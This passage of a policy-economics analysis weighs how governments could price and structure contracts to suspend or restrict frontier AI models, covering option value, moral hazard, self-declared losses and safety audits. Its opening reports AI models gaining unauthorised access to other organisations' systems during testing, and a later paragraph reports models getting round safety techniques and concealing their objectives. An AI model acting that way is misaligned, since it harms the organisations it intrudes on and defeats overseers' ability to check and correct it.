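Developers have also disclosed embarrassing evidence without payment. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and that Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. These disclosures are evidence that developers do not hide everything. They are weaker evidence that developers would disclose a flaw only they know of, because an organisation whose systems a model has entered may discover the intrusion and publicise it. The theory behind paying for disclosure is sound, but the evidence for it is only indirect, because no study of AI developers measures what they leave untested or unreported.

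### What people have proposed for AI

Proposals to pay AI developers for pauses, shutdowns or wrongful restrictions are rare. None of the prominent ones sets a premium, an exercise payment and a trigger.

The nearest thing to a bargain agreed in advance is a plan by the policy researcher Dean Ball. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The government would spend little money, but people injured by such misuse could not sue the developer, so they would bear part of the cost. Developers would be agreeing only to certification, so a right to suspend their models would need separate terms.

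The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would reduce developers' losses instead of compensating them. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers but none to improve their models. A less drastic option would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies would have to publish. Developers would keep earning money from existing models, and none of the four options the group outlines includes a payment. This approach suits a slowdown in development, but it would not help a developer whose existing model the government wants to switch off.

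People discussing kill switches online have also suggested that a regulator should control the switch, and that companies should be able to sue the regulator for damages if it uses the switch needlessly. Those damages would be compensation after the fact unless the terms were fixed beforehand.

Developers' public statements focus on procedure. On 4 June, eight days before the directive, Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. After the directive, the company still supported a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. A regulatory plan from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would let the government block models that fail independent tests, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Developers that broke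 the plan's rules would pay penalties based on their revenue.

OpenAI has also offered policymakers a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls it one of the first comprehensive proposals from a frontier developer, but finds that it gives far more detail on overriding other rules, such as state laws, than on the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess the danger. A contract for the right to restrict a model would also need those thresholds and assessors. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have gone further than either company's framework, in an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

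None of these statements, as reported, includes a request for compensation. A government should therefore not assume that it has to pay developers to accept a power to restrict their models, at least while they expect orders to be short and rare. A company facing a fourth 90-day renewal might want compensation, and by then it would have little reason to accept a small sum.

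## How such a right could be priced

A developer and a government negotiating the price of a right to restrict would probably start from very different figures. The developer would think first of what it would lose in a suspension, while the government would think of the harm a suspension might prevent, which could be many times larger. The price is whatever the two agree on, and need not match either figure.

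Suppose, using invented figures, that a 60-day suspension would cost a developer $20 million a day in margin (lost revenue minus avoided costs), or $1.2 billion in total. Both sides think there is a 5 percent chance of one suspension this year and no chance of two. The developer's expected loss is 5 percent of $1.2 billion, or $60 million.

If we ignore risk and administrative costs, a fair premium leaves the developer no better or worse off on average. It equals p × (L − K), where p is the chance of a suspension, L is the developer's loss and K is the exercise payment. With a 5% chance of suspension and a loss of $1.2 billion, the fair premium is $60 million if there is no exercise payment, $30 million if the exercise payment is $600 million, and zero if the government promises to cover the full loss.

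The government pays an average of $60 million a year under each of these contracts. Under the first it pays that amount every year, but under the last it pays $1.2 billion in about one year out of twenty and nothing in the rest. A real developer would also charge for the risk it keeps and for preparations such as building a nationality check.

The 5 percent annual rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. The United States has suspended a frontier model only once, which is far too little to estimate a rate from. The first premium would be $24 million at 2 percent and $120 million at 10 percent.

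The developer will often have a better idea of the chance of suspension than the government does. Suppose the government offers every developer $60 million a year with no exercise payment. A developer that puts its chance of suspension at 1 percent expects to lose $12 million and accepts. One that puts it at 20 percent expects to lose $240 million and refuses. The government would end up holding rights over the models it is least likely to need them for. Insurers call this adverse selection. A larger exercise payment reduces the problem. With a $30 million premium and $600 million on exercise, the riskier developer would lose $90 million on average after payments, instead of $180 million. If the exercise payment covered the whole loss, that developer would have no financial reason to refuse.

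### The value of waiting

To estimate what the right is worth to the public, suppose the government will learn during the year how dangerous the model is. There is a 5 percent chance it will learn that a suspension would avert $10 billion of harm. Otherwise, a suspension would avert only $0.1 billion. In either case, suspending the model costs society $1.2 billion, which is assumed for now to equal the developer's loss.

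If the government suspends the model today, before learning whether it is dangerous, it averts $595 million of harm on average but imposes a cost of $1.2 billion, an expected loss to society of $605 million. If the government holds the right and waits, it suspends the model only in the dangerous case, where society gains $8.8 billion. That case has a 5 percent chance, so the expected gain is $440 million. Without the right or any other power to act, the government would have to leave the model alone, and society would gain nothing.

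Arrow and Fisher worked out this kind of value for irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The standard example is a tract of wild land. A government that waits can still build on it next year, but once it builds, it can't get the wilderness back if people later turn out to value it highly. Waiting therefore has a value that a calculation based on the average costs and benefits expected today leaves out.

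Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value as a formula. Adapted to a suspension, where B is the harm averted and C is the cost to society, it is

value of waiting = E[max(B − C, 0)] − max(E[B] − C, 0)

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result for a government that learns B and then chooses whether to suspend. The second is the result for a government that has to choose today, using the average B. In the example, the first term is $440 million and the second is zero, because a government using the average B does best by doing nothing. The difference between the terms doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, and it can't be negative, because a government that learns B can still make the choice it would have made without knowing it.

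Fisher argues that this is the same quantity that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in business investment. In their example, a firm can build a widget factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. The formulas match because the chance to postpone and the information gained by waiting each have value only when the firm has both. Economists can therefore borrow results about financial options. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about this value need changing when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. That applies to AI because a government could cut off some users or functions and leave the rest of the model running.

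The formula also assumes that the warning comes in time. In Fisher's model, all the uncertainty disappears before the second decision. For a frontier model, that would mean evidence of danger reaches the government before the harm happens, officials recognise it, and switching the model off still helps. If these conditions hold only half the time, the right is worth $220 million instead of $440 million. If somebody has already stolen the weights, the right may be worth nothing.

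A late warning matters more when the initial suspicion is stronger. If the chance of the dangerous case rises from 5 to 20 percent, suspending the model today is worth $880 million on average, and waiting for a perfectly timed warning is worth $1.76 billion. If the warning has only a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, waiting is also worth $880 million, and if the chance is any lower, the government should suspend the model at once. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy: waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

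The comparison with wild land, where the cautious choice kept both possibilities open, can also mislead. A government can lift a suspension but can't undo a cyberattack or an epidemic, so suspending a model early sometimes preserves more choice than leaving it on. The developer's lost sales are irreversible too, but they usually matter less.

A short suspension for testing may be better than either course. If ten days of tests with the model switched off would reliably show whether it is dangerous, the government would pay society's cost of $200 million for a harmless model and the full $1.2 billion for a dangerous one. At the original 5 percent chance of danger, testing is worth about $250 million on average, which is less than waiting for a perfectly timed warning but slightly more than waiting for one that fails half the time. A contract could therefore usefully price a brief test suspension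 separately from a long one.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a decision made in stages is an option only if the holder has a credible right, a limited downside and a real choice to make later. A government holding a right to restrict models has a real choice later, but its right is credible only if the developer can't delay its use in court for a month. The government's downside also goes beyond the limited premium, because there is no limit on the harm that might occur while it waits.

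### Where the price would settle

The right averts $500 million of harm on average and costs the developer $60 million on average, so any total expected payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off than having no right at all. The government could sensibly pay more than the $440 million because that figure already subtracts the cost of the suspension. Paying the developer transfers money without adding to that cost, apart from the cost of raising taxes.

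Competition among developers would do little to lower the price within that range, because officials worried about one developer's model can't substitute a right to suspend another's. The possibility that the government could act without paying limits the price more.

Suppose an unpaid order would work in 80 percent of the cases where the government needed one, and would fail in the rest because no statute applied or a court blocked it. A contract would then avert only another $100 million of harm on average. The developer already expects to lose $48 million without compensation, so signing adds only $12 million to its expected loss. The price range falls from $60–500 million to $12–100 million. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would probably lower the price considerably, so a developer that wanted a good price would do better to sign before Congress acted.

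The government should avoid setting the price as a share of the harm averted. Under that rule, a developer whose model could do $20 billion of damage would earn more from the contract than one whose model could do $10 billion. A price based on the developer's loss doesn't reward danger in this way.

The exercise payment also affects how often the government uses the right. In the harmless case, a suspension would still avert $0.1 billion of harm. Officials who had already paid the premium and ignored the developer's loss might suspend the model for that small benefit, at a cost to society of $1.2 billion. The developer would then face a suspension every year, and its fair premium would be $1.2 billion. In this example, an exercise payment of more than $0.1 billion would remove the incentive to suspend a harmless model, provided officials cared about the money. A strict trigger could also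 prevent such suspensions.

### Why the standard option formula fits badly

Banks often price share options with a formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. It takes five inputs: the share's current price, the exercise price, the time until the option expires, the interest rate, and the share's volatility, which is how much its price tends to move. Banks don't have to forecast whether the share will rise to use it.

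A simple example shows why. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 in a year. An option to buy it at $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing. Someone who buys half a share for $50, using $40 of borrowed money, will end up with the same amount (ignoring interest). If the share rises, the half share is worth $60, which leaves $20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth $40, which leaves nothing. That investor put in $10 of her own money, so the option must also cost $10. At any other price, traders could make a riskless profit by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other.

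Economists have extended the method to assets other than shares. Titman (1985), in *Urban Land Prices Under Uncertainty*, used it to value vacant city land, whose owner can wait for more information before deciding what to build. Vandell and Staer (2024) applied it to later decisions, such as renovating, redeveloping or abandoning a building. Such estimates are reasonable for land because investors regularly buy and sell similar property.

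Three of the inputs needed to price a right to suspend a model are easy to find. The contract states the exercise payment and the expiry date, and anyone can look up an interest rate. The other two, the price and volatility of the underlying asset, are hard to find because the asset that corresponds to the share is the harm a suspension would avert, and nobody trades it. The argument that fixed the option's price at $10 depended on buying half a share, so it doesn't work here.

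The developer's own shares are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, states that the company had applied to list its stock on Nasdaq and that the stock had no public market before. Investors can now trade shares in the company, but they cannot trade a single model or the damage it might do to other people. A discovery that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws could even raise the share price while making a suspension more likely.

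Prediction markets come closer, since they sell contracts on particular events. Arel (2026) reports in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* that on 25 June, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of Fable 5 returning to American customers by 1 July at only about 30 percent. It returned that day. One result doesn't show that the market was wrong, but a government would hesitate to base a billion-dollar payment on a market where the developer's employees know much more than the other traders.

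The formula also assumes that prices move smoothly, so that traders can keep adjusting their holdings. But news about a dangerous model arrives suddenly, as the June directive did, with no gradual fall in price beforehand.

The worst problem may be that the developer controls the information. Greater volatility makes an option more valuable, and while a single shareholder usually can't decide how volatile a share is, a developer decides which tests to run and when to report them. Suppose the chance of the dangerous case falls from 5 to 2.5 percent while the harm averted in that case doubles to $20 billion. The average harm averted hardly changes, but the value of the right rises from $440 million to $470 million. If that value set the premium, the developer could earn more by leaving the government less certain about the worst case. A plain expected-loss calculation with its assumptions written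 out would look cruder but be easier for both sides to check.

### The options governments already hold

*Partial Takings*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, works like a call option over everything people own. The government can buy at any time for fair market value, and the owner gets no upfront premium. This corresponds to the full-cover contract in the pricing example, which pays the developer $1.2 billion on exercise and nothing beforehand. A power to suspend a model without compensation is an option with neither a premium nor an exercise payment.

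The price in eminent domain follows the market, so an owner whose property rises in value gets more when the government takes it. A contract with a fixed exercise payment doesn't adjust this way, and AI revenues can change very quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing for the company. At that pace, a loss of $20 million a day would pass $40 million a day within six months. A $600 million exercise payment that covered half the loss in January would cover less than a quarter by July. The parties would need to tie the payment to recent sales or renegotiate the contract every few months.

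An unpaid option also affects when owners invest. Timothy Riddiough's *The Economic Consequences of Regulatory Taking Risk on Land Value and Development Activity* (1997) is one of several studies that treat the date of construction as a choice. The general finding is that owners who expect no compensation build too early, much as some of North Carolina's forest owners cut their trees early. In Turnbull's *Land Development under the Threat of Taking* (2002), the threat of regulation makes owners plan to build sooner. Jou and Lee found the same effect in *How Does a Development Moratorium Affect Development Timing Choices and Land Values?* (2009) when a regulator announces a temporary ban in advance, because the announcement makes waiting less valuable.

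Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model today, or $1.1 billion by releasing it after three more months of testing. If it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that a new restriction will block the release and leave it with nothing. Waiting is worth only $880 million on average, so the developer releases the model today, although both it and the public would prefer the extra testing. A promise to pay $600 million if the restriction arrives would make the two choices equally valuable, and a larger payment would make waiting the better choice.

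This effect is probably weaker for AI than for land. Existing houses usually survive a later building ban, but the June directive also applied to models already on sale. A developer that hurries therefore gains some early revenue but little protection. The incentive to hurry would be much stronger under a law that exempted existing models, so drafters should avoid such an exemption if they don't intend to pay.

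### Letting the developer name its own loss

Because the developer knows its loss better than the government does, the government could ask it to declare a figure and then hold it to that figure. Lawyers and economists have suggested this for land since at least the 1980s. *Between Property and Liability* describes the best-known recent version, by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, in which owners would set a price at which they had to sell and would pay a fixed percentage of that price in tax each year. An owner who set the price too high would pay too much tax, and setting it too low would risk losing the property to a buyer.

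For a right to restrict, the developer would declare how much it would lose from a 60-day suspension and pay an annual fee of, say, 5 percent of that amount. If the government suspended the model, it would pay the developer the declared amount. A developer that accurately declared a loss of $1.2 billion would pay $60 million a year and be fully covered. The fee would go to the government because the developer would in effect be buying insurance against an existing power to suspend.

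If the fee rate matches the chance of a suspension, the developer has no reason to misstate its loss, but no strong reason to be honest either. Each extra dollar it declares adds five cents to its fee and five cents to its expected payment. But if the developer privately believes the chance is 10 percent, it expects ten cents back for each extra dollar. Doubling its declaration to $2.4 billion would add $60 million to its fee and $120 million to its expected payment. A developer that believes the chance is 1 percent would declare as little as possible. In both cases, the declaration would reflect the developer's opinion of its own model more than its loss.

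If a developer suddenly tripled its declared loss while its sales were flat, officials might ask what it had found in testing. But developers would soon realise that officials were reading the declarations this way, and would probably hide their opinions better.

A developer could also overstate its loss to discourage a suspension. If it declared $20 billion, the government would hesitate to act even on strong evidence. At a 5 percent rate, that declaration would cost the developer $1 billion a year. This is expensive for a model that earns about $7 billion a year, but a desperate company might pay it. A cap on declarations would help, but officials would have to estimate the loss themselves to set it.

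Understated losses are harder to prevent than undervalued land. Posner and Weyl's scheme deters undervaluation by letting anyone buy a building at its declared price, but a government worried about a dangerous model would not let just anyone buy the model's weights. If only the government can exercise the right, a developer that expects never to face a suspension can safely understate its loss and pay a lower fee.

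*Not Just Compensation* suggests also using a landowner's declared valuation to judge whether a property has been overdeveloped. An owner who had overdeveloped would receive no compensation, and otherwise the same valuation would determine the size of the award. A similar clause for AI could deny or reduce payment to a developer that had staked an unreasonable amount on a model it knew officials might suspend. Declaring a very high value, already expensive, would then also put the developer's payment at risk.

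None of these schemes has been tested much in practice. *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* notes that no active property market has moved to adopt self-assessment, even as an experiment, although academic interest is lively and few people are satisfied with the current methods. A government that first tried self-assessment on frontier models would be taking a considerable risk. A safer use would be to compare a developer's declaration with the figures it gives investors and tax authorities, since misstating those already carries penalties.

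### What counts as the developer's loss

Accounting choices alone can make the estimated daily loss several times larger or smaller. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That is about $183 million of revenue and $20 million of operating profit a day for the whole company. The invented developer's $20 million a day for one model is large by comparison, but operating profit understates the loss from a suspension because it subtracts salaries and research, which the developer would mostly have to keep paying.

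Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the service, gives a closer estimate of the loss. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, inferred from data on computing use that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent in the second quarter. At that margin, the third quarter's revenue would yield about $80 million a day, and a model responsible for 25 percent of that would account for $20 million. This may still understate the loss, because Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and a suspension would not necessarily reduce its bill. The loss would depend on whether the company could use the idle chips for something else.

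When a model is restricted, the developer keeps much of its revenue if customers move to its other products. During the June suspension, Anthropic left all its other models running. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of the company's annual revenue rate in May 2027 at $93 billion, on the grounds that Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models the order didn't cover.

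Those customers may pay less, however. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) and Anthropic's Opus models cost $25, so a customer who moved the same amount of work from Fable to Opus would pay half as much for output. If such switching recovered 60 percent of the margin in the invented example, the loss would fall to $8 million a day, or $480 million in total, and the fair premium with no exercise payment would fall from $60 million to $24 million.

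The parties could estimate switching from sales records, but a model as new as Fable 5 was in June has hardly any. Many subscribers could also use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June as part of a launch offer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. The first ten days of the suspension therefore cost Anthropic little immediate revenue from those subscribers, although some might have started paying extra later. The parties would need a schedule of assumed losses for the first months after a release, and the developer would argue for high figures.

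**The developer's own research.** A frontier model also helps its developer build the next one. Arel, who labels his post low-confidence, cites informal estimates by Anthropic employees that Mythos sped up their research about fourfold, and an estimate of 1.55 times from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If those figures compare Mythos with working without AI, the company would lose 180 days of ordinary research in 60 days without any model at the higher estimate, and 33 days at the lower. The true loss would be smaller, because staff could fall back on Opus 4.8. Nobody outside the company could check how much faster research goes with Mythos than with Opus 4.8, so a government would be wise to leave research delays out of the exercise payment and let the developer ask for a somewhat higher premium. Another reason to leave them out is that slower research may be what the government wants when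 it restricts a model's internal use.

A suspension can cost the developer much more than it costs society, because rivals earn some of the lost margin when customers switch to them. If rivals in the example gain $700 million and customers suffer $200 million of inconvenience, the suspension costs society $700 million instead of $1.2 billion, and the right's value to the public rises slightly to $465 million. The developer still loses $1.2 billion and will want a price based on that.

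An American government might not count those gains if they went abroad. Fortune (2026) suggested during the June suspension that foreign customers might switch to models from their own countries, although Europe, unlike China, largely lacked them. It also suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. If so, a suspension would also cost other developers money, and a contract with the suspended developer would not compensate them.

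**Lasting damage.** Some customers won't return after a restriction is lifted. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A contract could cover such losses by measuring the fall in the company's value, but the June episode shows how unreliable that would be. While the order was in force, FutureSearch lowered the pessimistic end of its forecast for Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. Anthropic also avoided the feared delay to its share sale, pricing its shares in November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. A payment based on mid-June estimates would have been far too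 high.

**Short product lives.** AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the launch of Fable 5.1 to 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 appeared. An 18-day suspension took up about a fifth of Fable 5's time as Anthropic's newest public model, and a 60-day one would have taken up 71 percent. Even a short suspension could therefore cost a developer most of what it hoped to earn from a model. But short product lives also limit the compensation a developer can fairly claim. If a replacement would have taken over most of the model's sales on day 30 of a suspension, the second 30 days would cost the developer much less than the first 30, unless the order covers the replacement too. A flat $20 million a day would then overpay the developer. The daily payment should fall as the model ages and stop when the developer can sell an approved successor to the same customers.

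## Whether payment would weaken developers' own safety work

A developer that loses money whenever the government suspends one of its models has a financial reason to make its models safer. If the government covers the loss, that reason weakens, a problem known as moral hazard. How much it weakens depends mainly on when the government pays. A developer that is paid whether or not a suspension occurs still bears the full cost of one, but a payment made only after a suspension reduces that cost, so the developer has less to gain from preventing it.

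### Building too much on land the government may take

Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld defended compensation as a form of insurance in 1984, but that year they also co-wrote the standard warning about it, *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984), which considers a government that may take land for a public project. They found that if the owner's use of the land doesn't affect the government's decision, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is inefficient.

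In the earlier example of a training run, full compensation led the developer to start a project that would lose money on average. A fixed payment would avoid this waste. If the government owed the developer the same $500 million after a ban whether or not it had trained a model, training would not increase the payment, so the developer would not start the run.

But that example left out the developer's ability to change the chance of a ban. The developer receives even a fixed payment only if a suspension happens, so it still has less reason to prevent one.

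Blume and colleagues also looked at cases where the owner's choices do affect the government's decision, and found that neither full compensation nor zero compensation is efficient in general. If the state avoids routing roads through expensive buildings, an owner who won't be compensated may build one just to keep a road away. A developer could likewise push its model into hospitals and payment systems partly because officials would then hesitate to switch it off. Compensation would weaken that incentive.

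Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the basic result, arguing that landowners invest efficiently under any compensation rule. But the landowners in his model also authorise how much land the government acquires, so they are on both sides of the transaction. A small group of AI developers would be in a comparable position only if they had to fund the compensation themselves, perhaps through an industry levy.

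### A developer that can lower its own risk

Suppose that a suspension would again cost the developer $1.2 billion, as in the pricing example, but that safety work can make one less likely. If the developer spends s million dollars in a year, the chance of a suspension that year is

p(s) = 0.2 × exp(−s/50)

With no spending, the chance is 20 percent. Each extra $1 million removes about 2 percent of whatever chance remains. If the government covers a share c of the loss, the developer chooses s to minimise the sum of its spending and the loss it still expects to bear:

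s + p(s) × (1 − c) × 1,200

If each extra $1 million of safety work cuts the developer's remaining expected loss by 2 percent, it is worth buying as long as that loss is above $50 million. Without compensation, the expected loss starts at $240 million, and the developer stops after spending about $78 million. If the government covers half the loss, it starts at $120 million and the developer stops after about $44 million. If the government covers 80 percent, it starts at $48 million, so even the first $1 million isn't worth spending.

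| Share of loss covered | Safety spending per year | Chance of suspension | Government's average payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $78 million | 4.2% | $0 |
| 25% | $64 million | 5.6% | $17 million |
| 50% | $44 million | 8.3% | $50 million |
| 80% | $0 | 20% | $192 million |

Raising the cover from 50 to 80 percent increases the payment for each suspension by 60 percent, from $600 million to $960 million. But the average annual cost nearly quadruples, because suspensions also become more common. An official who multiplied the new payment by the 4.2 percent chance of suspension from the years before the contract would budget $40 million a year, about a fifth of the true cost.

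The figures are invented, and no real developer would cut its safety spending to zero at a precise level of cover. Now suppose a model dangerous enough to suspend also does an average of $1.2 billion of harm to other people before officials stop it. Once that harm is counted, the best amount to spend rises from $78 million to about $113 million, which lowers the chance of a suspension to 2.1 percent. A developer that bears all of its own losses from a suspension but none of the harm to the public will therefore spend too little on safety even before anyone offers to compensate it.

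### Why the premium matters less

A fixed premium doesn't change this calculation. If the government pays the developer $50 million at the start of the year, the developer keeps the money whether or not a suspension follows. Another $1 million of safety work still removes 2 percent of the same expected loss, so the developer continues to spend $78 million on safety.

A contract that pays only a premium could increase safety spending. The pricing example assumed that an unpaid order would work in only 80 percent of the cases where the government needed one. A developer that expects to escape a fifth of its suspensions would spend about $67 million to prevent them. Once it has sold the government a dependable right, it can no longer count on escaping, so it would spend $78 million.

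Renewing the contract can weaken the developer's incentive to do safety work. Officials will want to update the premium, and the obvious method is to multiply the developer's loss by the chance of suspension they observed in the past year. Suppose safety work protects a model only in the year the developer does it. Then every dollar it cuts from this year's expected loss also comes off next year's premium. Ignoring interest, the developer has no financial reason to continue safety work, even though the contract contains no exercise payment.

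Car insurers encourage care by charging riskier drivers higher premiums. Under this scheme, the government would pay the premium to the developer, so adjusting it for risk would reward developers for being more dangerous. A developer could also profit by appearing more dangerous than it is. If officials raised their estimate of its risk from 4 to 8 percent, it would receive about $50 million more.

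One way to avoid this is to fix the premium for several years. Another is to base it on the average chance of suspension across all developers. With four developers in the pool, each would lose a quarter of the benefit of its own safety work through a lower premium. This has the same effect as 25 percent cover and leaves safety spending at about $64 million. Updating the premium to reflect a developer's sales is much less risky, since finding more customers doesn't make its model more dangerous. Officials would need to check its accounts but not judge its safety.

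### Leaving part of the loss with the developer

The simplest way to limit how much exercise payments weaken safety work is to keep them small. Officials then need to know roughly what a suspension costs the developer, but not how careful the developer was. In the example, a payment covering 25 percent of that cost reduces safety spending by about 18 percent, and one covering 50 percent reduces it by 44 percent, so doubling the cover more than doubles the reduction.

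How the contract divides the loss also affects what the developer does during a suspension. The government could pay nothing for the first 30 days and the full daily loss after that, or it could pay half the daily loss throughout. Either arrangement would cost it $600 million over 60 days. Under the first, the developer loses nothing after day 30 by taking another month to repair the flaw. Under the second, it loses $10 million for each extra day it takes, which is a good reason to prefer paying half throughout.

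If a developer could insure the uncovered half of its loss elsewhere, it would be fully covered. Economists have found little private insurance against legal change, but a contract that relies on the developer bearing part of its loss should still forbid it from transferring that part to anyone else.

### Paying only developers that took proper care

A government could cover more of the loss without weakening safety work if it refused to pay careless developers. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed two rules of this kind for land regulation in 1994. Under their ex ante rule, the owner receives full compensation if developing the land was efficient given what people knew at the time, and nothing otherwise. Under their ex post rule, the government pays full compensation if its regulation turns out to be inefficient, and nothing otherwise.

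Payment tied to care can produce more safety than no payment at all. In the example, the ex ante rule could promise full cover to any developer that spends at least $78 million on effective safety work. Complying would cost a developer $78 million in total. Falling short would leave it without cover and with at least about $128 million in combined spending and expected losses, so it would comply. The government could raise the standard to $113 million, the best level for the public, and the developer would still prefer to meet it. The chance of suspension would then fall to 2.1 percent, and the government would pay $25 million a year on average.

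All this assumes that auditors can tell whether the developer met the standard, though they don't have to be right every time. If they never fail a compliant developer, the $78 million standard requires them to catch a noncompliant one about 37 percent of the time, and the $113 million standard requires about 74 percent. Auditors could easily count the money spent, but that would prove little, because a company can spend $113 million on safety research that does nothing for the model in question. They would have to inspect the safeguards, the security around the weights and the tests the developer ran.

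Auditors would need unusual access. Anthropic's chief executive calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These evaluators could see whether a developer followed its own procedures, and their reports could be used to decide whether it qualifies for payment. They would find it harder to judge whether the procedures were good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. Auditors probably can't measure alignment reliably if the developer can't.

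Under a negligence exclusion, the government promises to pay but may refuse after a suspension if it finds that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is cheaper than regular audits because nobody has to inspect developers whose models never cause trouble. But the examiner must decide what a careful company would have done months earlier, and knowing what went wrong makes most precautions look inadequate. A developer that expects a harsh verdict will put little value on the promise. With annual audits, it can be more certain that its safety work qualifies before the money is at stake, so audits seem the better choice for a handful of large companies.

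The ex post rule would require an examiner to judge the government's decision instead of the developer's care. It resembles paying developers whose models prove safe, which the fairness argument supports. A developer with a dangerous model would bear its whole loss, so it would still have reason to prevent danger. Developers would have less reason to prevent false alarms, which matters if better records or clearer test results would have reassured officials. The larger obstacle is that the examiner would have to estimate the harm a model would have done if officials had left it running, which nobody can observe after a successful suspension.

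### Separate rewards for prevention and reporting

A government wants developers both to prevent dangers and to report any they find, but using one payment for both creates a conflict. In the earlier disclosure example, the government had to cover 80 percent of the suspension loss to make reporting as attractive as silence. Here, the same coverage would lead the developer to stop spending on safety altogether, though it would still report every danger promptly.

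Governments face the same conflict when they pay farmers for diseased animals. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a farmer who first decides how much to spend on keeping disease out and then, if the herd becomes infected, whether to report it. Officials can't see what precautions the farmer took, and they learn about an infection only if the farmer reports it or government surveillance detects it.

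In the model, full compensation leaves a farmer better off with a sick herd than a healthy one. Suppose a farm earns $100,000 a year before spending $10,000 on disinfection and other precautions, so a healthy year leaves $90,000. If the herd falls ill and the government pays for every lost animal and all lost business, the farmer still receives $100,000 but has no precautions to pay for.

Gramig and colleagues recommend using a separate instrument for each problem, with a fine for concealment to make farmers report infections and compensation to encourage them to prevent infections. Officials don't know how much each farmer stands to gain from silence, so they have to set the fine high enough to make even the farmer with the least reason to report do so. To encourage prevention, they test the herd and, over at least part of the range of infection rates, pay less compensation when a larger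 share of animals is infected, because a large outbreak suggests that the farmer neglected precautions.

US policy at the time paid farmers what their animals would have been worth if healthy, so total compensation rose with the number infected. Gramig and colleagues thought this might even encourage infection, although the government did not compensate farmers for lost business. They considered their own approach closer to that of Belgium and the Netherlands, which penalised farmers who waited to report disease by paying nothing for animals already dead and only part of the value of sick ones.

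The AI equivalent would combine a heavy penalty for concealing a known danger with a modest exercise payment that shrinks as the danger proves more serious. If a developer stood to lose $1.2 billion by reporting a danger and had a 20 percent chance of being discovered if it didn't, the penalty would have to be $4.8 billion to secure reporting without compensation. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, $1.2 billion would be enough. Better inspection therefore makes the threat more believable, because a court is much more likely to enforce the smaller penalty. The regulator would have to use the developer's internal test records to determine what the developer knew and when.

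Severity is also an unreliable measure of a developer's care. Gramig and colleagues accept that some diseases spread so easily that even a careful farmer's herd may become badly infected, and in those cases they would not reduce the payment for a large outbreak. Similarly, a new jailbreak that works on every company's models would be poor evidence that any one developer had been careless, and much weaker evidence than a jailbreak that works on only one company's model. Examiners could test rivals' models with the same technique before deciding whether to reduce the payment, which is roughly the comparison Anthropic wanted the government to make in June.

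### What else makes a developer careful

Developers have reasons to do safety work besides avoiding the cost of a suspension, which is the only reason included in the example. They did safety work for years before June 2026, even though no government had suspended a frontier model. They also worry about lawsuits, customers, staff and their own consciences, and a government payment would leave most of these concerns in place.

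Suppose a model dangerous enough to suspend also costs the developer $600 million in lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff, none of which the government covers. Without compensation, the developer would spend about $99 million on safety. If the government covered 80 percent of the original $1.2 billion, the developer would spend $61 million, and the chance of suspension would be about 6 percent instead of 20. Payment would still weaken the developer's safety work considerably but not end it.

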